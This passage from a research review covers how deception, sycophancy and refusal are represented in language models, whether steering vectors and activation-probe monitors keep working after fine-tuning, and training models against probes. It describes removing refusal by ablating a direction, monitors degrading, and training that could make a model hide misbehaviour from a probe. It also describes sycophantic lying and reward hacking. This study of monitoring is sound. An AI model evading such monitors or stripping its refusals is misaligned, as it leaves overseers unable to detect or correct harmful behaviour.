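Models' representations of instructed and spontaneous lies seem to overlap only partly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies worked less well on spontaneous ones. Directions from each setting could also induce or suppress deception in the other. These results would fit if both kinds of lie shared a component and instructed lies also involved features specific to following an instruction. A probe trained only on instructed lies would then rely partly on those features, making it less accurate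 on spontaneous lies.

### Does preference tuning or reinforcement learning concentrate deception?

None of these subspace studies compares a model before and after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Studies that compare training stages mostly measure behaviour, and their results differ on when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the public checkpoints of three models. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference tuning. Preference tuning increased it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

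*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. When the user objected on questions the model could answer correctly, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' closest test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. It was already high after SFT because they used maths and medical questions and increasingly elaborate objections.

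The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models already give weight to a suggestion in the prompt, whereas abandoning an answer when a user objects comes from post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result. Ying and colleagues studied sycophantic lies told in response to a suggestion in the prompt, so their geometric result may not apply to the behaviour that Blank and colleagues measured.

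Blank and colleagues also showed that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers affects sycophancy. In OLMo's DPO data, a sycophantic model wrote many of the preferred answers, and a much less sycophantic one wrote the corresponding rejected answers. Swapping them in that part of the data reduced the trained model's sycophancy rate to 0.6%. Six other contrastive methods, including ORPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly reduced sycophancy, so the cause was spread across the data. A signal spread this way can still move activations along a single direction.

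Yang and colleagues found a sycophancy direction in each of the three finished models. Adding it made answers much more sycophantic in two of them. Preferred answers in the DPO-style data also scored higher along the direction than rejected ones, so preference tuning may push models that way. They used the direction to compare training data, but not to measure how many dimensions sycophancy occupied at each stage.

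The evidence on reinforcement learning mostly concerns rotation and the gap between what models represent and what they output. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect the truth in models that had learned to always give the same verdict. It also cites Nabi's finding that one reinforcement learning method rotated the direction while a refitted probe stayed accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's claims depend less on its measured beliefs, though this result is behavioural.

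There is no good evidence that preference tuning or reinforcement learning concentrates deception in fewer dimensions. Ying and colleagues' comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either method. If anything, it suggests that post-training spreads deception across more dimensions. When sycophantic lies move away from other falsehoods, a direction that once partly covered both no longer does, so representing both takes more dimensions.

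## Do steering vectors keep working after fine-tuning?

A steering vector that raises or lowers refusal will keep working after fine-tuning only if it still points along the direction that controls refusal, its length still suits the size of the model's activations, and the later layers respond to the vector as they did before. Fine-tuning can change any of these without changing the others.

### Direction, scale and response

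Suppose fine-tuning rotates the controlling direction by 30° and the developer keeps adding the old vector, which has length one. The vector's component along the new direction is cos 30°, or 87% of the intended strength. It also has an unwanted component of sin 30°, or 0.50, at right angles to the new direction. Multiplying the vector by 1.15 would restore the intended strength, but it would also raise the unwanted component to 0.58.

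| Rotation | Push along the new direction | Push in other directions | Push in other directions after restoring full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 3.73 |

A moderate rotation of the concept's direction therefore weakens an old steering vector only slightly, and the greater risk is side effects. These come from the part of the vector that no longer lines up with the concept, and how serious they are depends on which way that part points. Random vectors of similar length usually have little effect, but this part isn't random and could lie along a direction the model still uses for something else.

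Refitting a probe on the fine-tuned model is not the best way to find the new steering direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions ranging from a probe adjusted for how activations vary to a plain difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not hold for refusal.

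The scale of a steering vector matters because too large a vector ruins the text. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B towards 500 concepts, adding a vector at every layer and scoring the results from 0 to 2. The best vectors computed from activations scored 0.207 when their length was 4% of the typical activation's, and 0.017 at 8%, where the text degenerated. If fine-tuning halved the length of the activations, a fixed vector would double in relative size and could ruin the text in the same way. Steering a single layer may be less sensitive to scale. Directional ablation avoids the problem because it removes the activation's component along the chosen direction, whatever its size.

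How later layers respond to a steering vector is harder to check. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors at most layers helped. But when the shift from an early layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. The right direction therefore depends on the layer where the developer adds it. This matters if fine-tuning moves the controlling direction to another layer, as R2D2 did when it moved the direction from layer 24 to the first layer.

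### Reusing vectors in related models

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at all layers of a model and added them, unchanged, to related models. The table shows the improvement from these transferred vectors as a share of the improvement from each model's own vectors.

| Model | Base model's vectors in the instruct model | Instruct model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94% | 38% |
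| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 28% |

Steering vectors from a base model kept more than half of their benefit after post-training, but vectors from the instruct model worked much less well on the base model. One possible reason is that a base model's vectors also have to produce behaviour that an instruct model already has, such as how it begins a solution. In a maths version of Qwen 2.5 7B, starting each answer with the word "To" gave about three-quarters of the improvement from the last layer's vector. An instruct model's vectors would not need to supply this opening, so they would help a base model less.

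Refusal in Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction did not work in the chat model. The difference may arise because Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors for their effect on the answers instead of taking a difference in mean activations. Vectors trained this way should transfer better if post-training leaves the later layers largely unchanged.

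Reinforcement learning seems to leave some vectors usable too. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for self-reflection in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and subtracted it to make the model recheck its work less often. They used the same vector in Nemotron and DeepScaleR, which other teams had made by training the DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning. Words that signal reflection fell by 73% in the original, 48% in Nemotron and 59% in DeepScaleR, and all three solved more maths problems. However, reflection is part of a model's reasoning style, and the reinforcement learning was not meant to prevent changes to it.

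### How a refusal vector acts on later layers

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how a refusal vector takes effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. It treats each model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. When the vector could act through only 8% to 11% of the connections, with the rest held at their unsteered values, it still produced 85% of its full effect on the model's token preferences.

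In Gemma and Llama, the difference-in-means vector and two vectors trained on example answers pointed in very different directions, with cosines between them of only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of 65° to 84°). Yet their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector worked for the others. Very different vectors can therefore act through the same later parts of the model. This makes a low cosine between the old and new refusal directions weak evidence that the old vector has stopped working, so developers need to test it on the fine-tuned model.

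Most of the vector's effect on attention goes through the values. An attention head uses queries and keys to calculate a weight aⱼ for each earlier token j, which determines how much the head reads from that token. The value pathway, here a single matrix W, determines what the head copies. If steering adds the same vector s to every token's activation, the head's output, ignoring normalisation, is

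Σ aⱼ(hⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼhⱼW + sW

The last term does not depend on which tokens the head attends to, because the weights aⱼ add up to one. In one Gemma head, this term promoted words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition".

When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights as they were without steering, the steering effect fell by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%, and removing the steering vector's direct input to the MLP blocks reduced it by 45%. A steering vector made before fine-tuning should therefore work better after changes to where the model attends than after changes to the value matrices and MLP blocks. Cheng and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so this prediction is untested.

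### Removing most of a vector's entries

Cheng and colleagues also set entries of the vectors to zero, starting with the least important as measured by gradients. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. With Llama's difference-in-means vector, suppressing refusal took far fewer entries than inducing it. When only 9 of the 3,072 entries remained, subtracting the vector made the model answer 83% of harmful requests from StrongREJECT, compared with 87% for the full vector. Adding the nine-entry vector made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector.

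This concentration is in coordinates, so it doesn't show how many directions refusal uses. It suggests that many entries contribute little to a vector's effect. That may be why Siu and colleagues, who chose coordinates by size rather than effect, kept about half of them.

In Gemma, randomly removing about 40% of the entries also left most of the effect intact. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal signal is redundant across many dimensions. But a vector that has lost 40% of its entries at random still has about 60% of its push along the original direction, which could explain the result more simply if the full vector is stronger than necessary. Steering also worsened Gemma's prediction of ordinary text, and a sparse vector worsened it more. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 12.8 without steering to 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries removed.

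### Steering written into the weights

Developers can also build steering into a model before releasing it. If d is a direction of length one and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, then

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

removes a share a of everything that W writes along d. A plus sign amplifies it instead. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits in five chat models, either to suppress refusal or to make answers shorter. They then trained all the weights further, using either SFT on general instructions or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful requests and the average length of answers, in tokens, when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

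| Model | Refusal: original → edited | Refusal: after SFT | Refusal: after RL | Length: original → edited | Length: after SFT | Length: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% → 8% | 63% | 8% | 82 → 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 1% | 51% | 1% | 170 → 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% → 4% | 45% | 3% | 130 → 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99% → 12% | 86% | 14% | 31 → 17 | 27 | 15 |
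| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% → 4% | 62% | 10% | 127 → 72 | 128 | 75 |

Both edits survived reinforcement learning almost intact, but SFT undid 69% of the refusal edit on average. Only about 260 of the 262,144 SFT examples (0.1%) were refusals. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training methods, because the data and settings also differed. For instance, the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT.

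Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades to the extent that training works against it. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier version from an ICLR 2026 workshop, says more simply that steering persists unless the training data contradicts it. SOLAR doesn't fit this rule well, because its answers returned to full length although little in the data encouraged long ones. The brevity results for the Llama models are also less certain because Glass and colleagues don't report how SFT affects answer length in unedited models. The SFT data may itself have taught the models to be brief.

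Where refusal came back, the models had recovered it by some means other than reversing the edit. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The updates changed the matrices' output along the direction d about three times as much as their output along a random direction. But in the models where the edit had removed d completely, the new pattern had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the pattern the edit had deleted.

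If that route bypasses d, ablating d again should have little effect on the recovered refusal. Glass and colleagues expect this but did not test it or compute a new refusal direction in the trained models. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore cannot replace testing the model's behaviour. Glass and colleagues recommend steering the model while it runs, where possible, because developers can then recompute the vector after each round of training.

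### Mapping a vector into another model

Unrelated models share no axes and often differ in their number of dimensions, so a vector from one needs translating before it can steer another. The usual solution is to run both models on the same text and fit a linear map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b

If the map from model A's activations to model B's is x → Mx + b, a steering vector v in model A becomes Mv in model B. The offset b cancels because v is a difference between activations. *PRISM* (2026) fits such a map between a smaller model and a larger one from the same family, using only harmless inputs. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages directions from several models, then reconstructs the averaged direction in a new model using that model's activations on a shared set of texts.

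Another problem in transferring a steering vector between models is choosing which layers to pair. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, October 2026) trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method rebuilds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. To steer a model that has no refusal vector, the method maps its activations into the space of a model that has one, applies the vector there, and maps the resulting change back. This suppressed refusal far more often than the alternatives they tried, including pairing layers by relative depth.

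Mapping still seems to weaken steering vectors more than probes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped steering vectors kept less of their effect than mapped probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the 12 met the thresholds set in advance for a clear result.

These maps may not help much after fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found that when harmless training weakens refusal, it mainly moves activations on harmful requests. A map fitted on harmless text would therefore capture almost no change and return the old vector nearly unaltered. Recomputing the vector as a difference in means avoids this problem and takes only a few hundred prompts.

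### Who gains from a concentrated concept

When one direction controls refusal, a developer can make a model more or less cautious without retraining it. Anyone else who can alter the model's activations or weights can use the same direction to turn off refusal. Spreading refusal over several directions should make both the adjustment and the attack harder. Glass and colleagues cite ReFAT and extended refusals as training that blocks such attacks.

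Adding a vector makes a model refuse if that direction is sufficient for refusal, but ablating it stops refusal only if the direction is necessary. A model with several routes to refusal can have many directions that are each sufficient without any one being necessary. Coalson and Hong's Llama 3 model was close to this, since any one of three directions could induce refusal but ablating all ten directions barely reduced it.

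A developer could therefore still use a single vector to make such a model more cautious. Correcting over-refusal would be harder, because it requires reducing refusal, which is also what an attacker wants to do. This difficulty could matter in practice, because training that distributes refusal can increase over-refusal, as DeepRefusal did in Llama 3.

The balance also depends on who can access the activations. A company that runs a model on its own servers and shows users only the text can steer along a concentrated direction without giving outsiders the same control. With open weights, everyone has that control, and distributed refusal blocks only some of the ways to misuse it. Glass and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on data chosen for that purpose.

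## Do monitors that read activations keep working after fine-tuning?

A monitor that reads activations usually consists of a probe and a threshold, and raises an alarm when the probe's score passes the threshold. A probe trained before fine-tuning needs less to keep working afterward than an old steering vector does, because it doesn't have to affect later layers. It works as long as harmful and harmless requests still get different scores and the threshold still lies between them.

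### How far can a concept rotate?

Suppose that the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two clouds whose centres are a distance d apart. Each cloud is normally distributed with standard deviation s in every direction. The probe scores an activation by its component along a unit vector that initially points from one centre to the other. If fine-tuning turns the line between the centres by an angle θ, the clouds' average scores end up d cos θ apart. The scores within each cloud still have standard deviation s, because the spread is the same in every direction.

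The score of a random harmful request minus that of a random harmless one has a normal distribution with mean d cos θ and standard deviation √(s² + s²) = s√2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d cos θ / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table uses d = 3s and a threshold halfway between the original average scores. The rotations leave the midpoint between the clouds where it was.

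| Change after fine-tuning | AUC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 93% | 7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.967 | 90% | 10% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.856 | 77% | 23% |
| Rotation by 80° | 0.644 | 60% | 40% |
| Both clouds shift by 2s towards higher scores | 0.983 | over 99% | 69% |
| Both clouds shift by 2s towards lower scores | 0.983 | 31% | under 1% |

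A rotation of 30° does little harm because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first. If both clouds of activations shift by the same amount, every score changes equally, so AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold can become useless. Developers can correct for the shift by resetting the threshold, and they need only harmless requests to set it for a particular rate of false alarms.

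Real activations don't form round clouds, so the angle alone isn't enough to tell whether a probe still works. If fine-tuning doubled the spread of the scores without any rotation, AUC would fall to 0.856, as it does after a rotation of 60°. A rotation can also leave the probe's performance intact. If fine-tuning added a second way to tell the classes apart and kept the first, the difference between the centres might change from (3, 0) to (3, 2). This is a rotation of 34°, but the difference along the first axis, which the probe uses, is still 3.

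### Moving a probe to a distilled or instruction-tuned model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of that model. One successor is an instruction-tuned chat model from the same developer. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

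The training prompts were the 250 safe requests in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, and its 200 unsafe ones. Tsatsos always tested the probe on kinds of request absent from its training data. The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's difference in means and its successor's. The last column applies the formula above to the AUC of a new probe trained on the successor.

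| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Formula's prediction for old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.932 |
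| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.940 |

The old probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new one, but the classes were also easier to separate in the successors, which roughly made up for the loss. The formula comes within 0.02 of the old probe's AUC in seven of the eight cases. In the distilled models, the old probe did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because some of the rotation added a new component without removing the old one.

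The size of the rotation did not predict how the AUC would change. To test whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median. Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts and rotated the prompt-length direction further. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be a general effect of this much training rather than one specific to safety.

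Models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone could not serve as a test of the probe, because their activations had barely changed. The average cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998.

### What the prompt's words explain

A probe could keep working after fine-tuning only because it responds to alarming words in the prompt, which fine-tuning doesn't change. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, based on short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the base models' probes.

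The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark with 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. Moving the probes to the successors changed their AUCs by between −0.015 and +0.053, so they also kept working on this benchmark after fine-tuning. But it is unclear whether Llama's probe detected anything beyond the wording of the requests.

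The false alarms on OR-Bench were a bigger problem. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. The AUCs on the same requests changed by at most 0.042, so the scores must have shifted relative to the threshold, as in the last two rows of the first table. Choosing the threshold on another dataset doesn't solve this. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, even in the base models.

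### Why did other probes fail within 1,500 steps?

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026), by contrast, linear probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. The activations still contained the information, but the probes no longer read it correctly.

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this. The first is how much training the models had already had. Dingeto trained small models from scratch, with eight layers and 256 dimensions. Other training runs in the same study lasted only 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 could be a large part of such a model's whole training. Tsatsos started from models that had finished a long pretraining. The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked also changed direction considerably between early and late pretraining.

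The probes also had to detect different things. Dingeto's stories came from a template with slots for details such as a character's name, a place and an object, and the probes had to identify which of up to 20 words filled a slot. That requires many directions to stay in place, whereas a harmfulness probe needs only one broad distinction to remain after fine-tuning.

Finally, Dingeto's probes could rely less on the wording of the text because they read the activation at a sentence that was the same in every story. The model had to carry the details there from earlier tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the request, which could include alarming words.

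No one has varied these factors one at a time, but a study of ordinary chat models suggests that what the probe reads matters a great deal. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then fine-tuned the models or quantized them, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Duan counted an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

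Quantization alone caused a large drop in about 2% of cases, compared with 43% for fine-tuning with LoRA and 54% for LoRA on top of a quantized model. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended with an AUC below 0.70.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Large drops after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 50–54% |
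| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 28–31% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | 8–12% |

(The ranges in the last column come from Duan's totals for each probe, which include quantization. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the uncertainty is small.)

The most stable probe used XSTest, which Tsatsos also trained on, so the choice of dataset may partly explain Tsatsos's good result. Duan calls this probe a refusal-compliance probe, but its labels mark whether a request is safe, not whether the model refuses it. The least stable probe, like Dingeto's, was trained to detect specific details in the text. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, which probably changed the activations this probe read.

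Where a probe reads may also matter. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, and Tsatsos read the end of the request itself. In Cao, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, old harmfulness probes held up much better at the end of the request, so a monitor that only needs to recognise harmful requests should last longer if it reads there. Probes that read the model's answers may be less durable than probes that read the prompt. In a small test by Duan, they lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes.

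### Repairing a probe without labels

If the information is still there, developers can correct the probe without any new labels. As with steering vectors, they fit a linear map between the two models, this time from the new activations to the old ones:

h_old ≈ A h_new + b

The old probe scores an activation as w·h + c, so its score on the mapped activation is

w·(A h_new + b) + c = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·b + c)

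The result is an ordinary linear probe on the new model. Its weights Aᵀw correct for rotation and stretching, and its offset corrects for a shift.

Dingeto fitted such a map on about 7,000 pairs of activations and restored the probe's original accuracy in all nine cases. A pure rotation restored only about half of it. The rest required stretching or skewing the space along about 16 to 64 dimensions, so the angle between two directions can't fully describe what further training does.

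Duan's maps repaired all 111 of the probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, but on average the probes recovered much more. After repair, the harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before fine-tuning, and the probes for personal information also returned to their original level. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse.

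A successful repair doesn't prove that the new model represents the concept as the old one did. The map is trained to predict the old model's activations from the new model's, so the repaired probe estimates how the old model would have represented the text. This is fine for a property of the request, such as whether it mentions a bomb. If the probe is meant to detect the new model's own behaviour, it may report the old model's behaviour instead.

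A monitor also can't be repaired if the activations no longer contain the information it reads. Dingeto trained Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, with extra linear predictors that kept certain words readable from its activations, then continued training without them. Within 250 steps, the AUC of freshly fitted probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85. After 2,000 steps, it was close to that of a model that had never had the predictors. A concept that is readable only because developers trained for it may therefore become harder to read once they stop.

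### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

A harder test is to move a probe between models that do not share a parent. In November, Alpman and Altun (*Train Once, Transfer Where?*, 2026) did this for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they ran both models on 600 neutral, unlabelled sentences and found the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's. This method, called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, preserves lengths and angles.

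They measured how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (AUC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5)

In the first 12 pairs, difference-in-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their performance on tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as recognising unsafe requests or hard maths problems. On XSTest, the transferred probes had an AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.976 for probes trained on the new model. The share fell to 86% for judging whether statements were true. Transfer was also weaker for sycophancy, partly because the models were sycophantic on different prompts.

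More flexible maps matched the activations on the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes worse, even with 20,000 sentences. A map fitted only on neutral text can shrink the directions in which that text varies little, and some of those directions carry the concept. Dingeto found that a rotation was not enough, which seems to contradict this result, but that map was fitted on the same kind of story that the probes were applied to, so the directions the probes needed also varied in the fitting data. For a fine-tuned model, developers should probably fit the map on text like the traffic they monitor.

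On the maths task, the transferred probe kept about 95% of its advantage even though its cosine similarity with the new model's own probe was only about 0.13. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a probe has failed, as it is for steering vectors.

A new probe trained on only 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task, did as well as a transferred one, so transfer is mainly useful when developers have lost the original examples or aren't allowed to share them. Transferred probes also need a carefully chosen threshold. When Alpman and Altun set it for 5% false alarms using harmless prompts from another dataset, 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest raised an alarm. When they set it using safe prompts from XSTest instead, the rate fell to about 5%, and the probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts.

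### Using a probe as the training signal

In all of these studies, training changed the probe's readings only as a side effect. Developers can also train a model directly on a probe's score, hoping that if it stops representing its answers as harmful or dishonest, it will also stop giving such answers. Libon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained two models to be less harmful: a Llama 3 8B chat model whose refusal direction had been ablated, and a Mistral 7B model with little safety training. They trained a third, the reasoning model Qwen 3 14B, to be more honest.

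At each step the model wrote answers, and one or more probes scored every token of them. A score z above zero means harmful or dishonest. The loss was

L = average over tokens of Σ max(0, 1 + z) + β L_KL

where the sum covers all the probes. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token with −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. The loss contains no examples of good answers, so nothing in it teaches the model to refuse.

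Libon and colleagues compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every training step, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations. Frozen probes failed as a training signal because the activations shifted past the fixed threshold while the model kept giving harmful answers. Updated probes made the models substantially less harmful and largely preserved their scores on tests of general ability. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

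The less harmful models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Often they changed the subject, for example by answering a request about a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, or they appeared to comply but left out anything usable. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text, so part of the fall in harmfulness came from a loss of coherence. The honesty training did not cause this loss of coherence.

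These answers also explain why ablating refusal barely affected the trained models. Ablation changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama 3 chat model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. A model that seldom refuses has little refusal to remove, so these small changes aren't evidence that refusal had spread over more dimensions.

### Can a new probe still read the concept?

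During training, the weights of the updated linear probes turned up to about 90° from their starting direction. Libon and colleagues then fitted linear probes from scratch on the finished models. The table shows the best AUC across layers.

| Model and test data | Before training | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmful answers | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
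| Llama, harmful answers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, instructed lies | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The concepts remained almost as readable as before. New probes did equally well on models trained against frozen probes and on those trained against updated probes, so harmfulness stayed just as readable without the updates. Updating the probes did improve the models' behaviour.

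There are two reasons for caution. The labelled answers in the harmfulness test came from an existing dataset, not from the trained models. The AUCs therefore show that harmful text written by others can still be detected, which is easier than detecting harm in a model's own, altered answers. The honesty probes were also weakest on MASK, the test that showed the improvement in honesty, where a linear probe had an AUC of only 0.73 even before training.

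An earlier paper, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), used a probe more indirectly, to choose training pairs. Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.977 afterwards. When a text classifier picked the pairs instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but newly fitted probes reached an AUC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 for probes newly fitted after training with the probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference tuning with a probe rewards the model for keeping the distinction that the probe detects. They ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference may be partly noise.

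### Where the gradient goes

The two experiments differ in how the probe's score reaches the model's weights. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make this difference explicit. If a model π writes an answer y and ρ is the penalty computed from the probe's score, the average penalty changes with the weights in two ways:

∇E[ρ] = E[ρ ∇log π(y)] + E[∇ρ]

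The first term makes heavily penalised answers less likely. The second changes the activations that the probe reads, which changes the penalty for a given answer. Only the second can directly lower the penalty without changing what the model writes. Libon and colleagues' loss includes the second term. In Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiment, the probe was used only to choose between finished answers, so no gradient passed through its score.

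Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied language models of up to 32 billion parameters in work published in November. When no gradient flowed through the probe's score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. When gradients did flow through it, training against reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task) badly damaged the original probe, but a refitted linear probe worked. Across their experiments, refitted linear probes recovered the concept in most but not all settings.

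Fel and colleagues also returned to the harmfulness experiment from Zurich and Tübingen. They scored each answer with a fixed difference-in-means direction, using activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Training could not change how that copy represented a given text, so the model being trained could increase its reward only by writing something different. At the same level of general ability, this made the model less harmful than continuously updated probes did, and it preserved monitoring better. Computing the probe's input with a frozen model may therefore be a better solution than updating the probe.

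### Should developers train against their monitors?

Critics think developers should never train a model to lower a probe's score. In a 2025 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Such training can lower the score by improving the model's behaviour or by changing how its activations represent that behaviour, and developers can't tell from the score which has happened. In the second case, the model still misbehaves but the probe no longer detects it. This risk is most serious for deception, because the model's answers may give no sign that anything is wrong.

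Libon and colleagues reply that their results count against a categorical ban. Training improved the models' behaviour, and a simple new probe trained on labelled examples could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. They accept that their frozen probes illustrate the critics' concern, and leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

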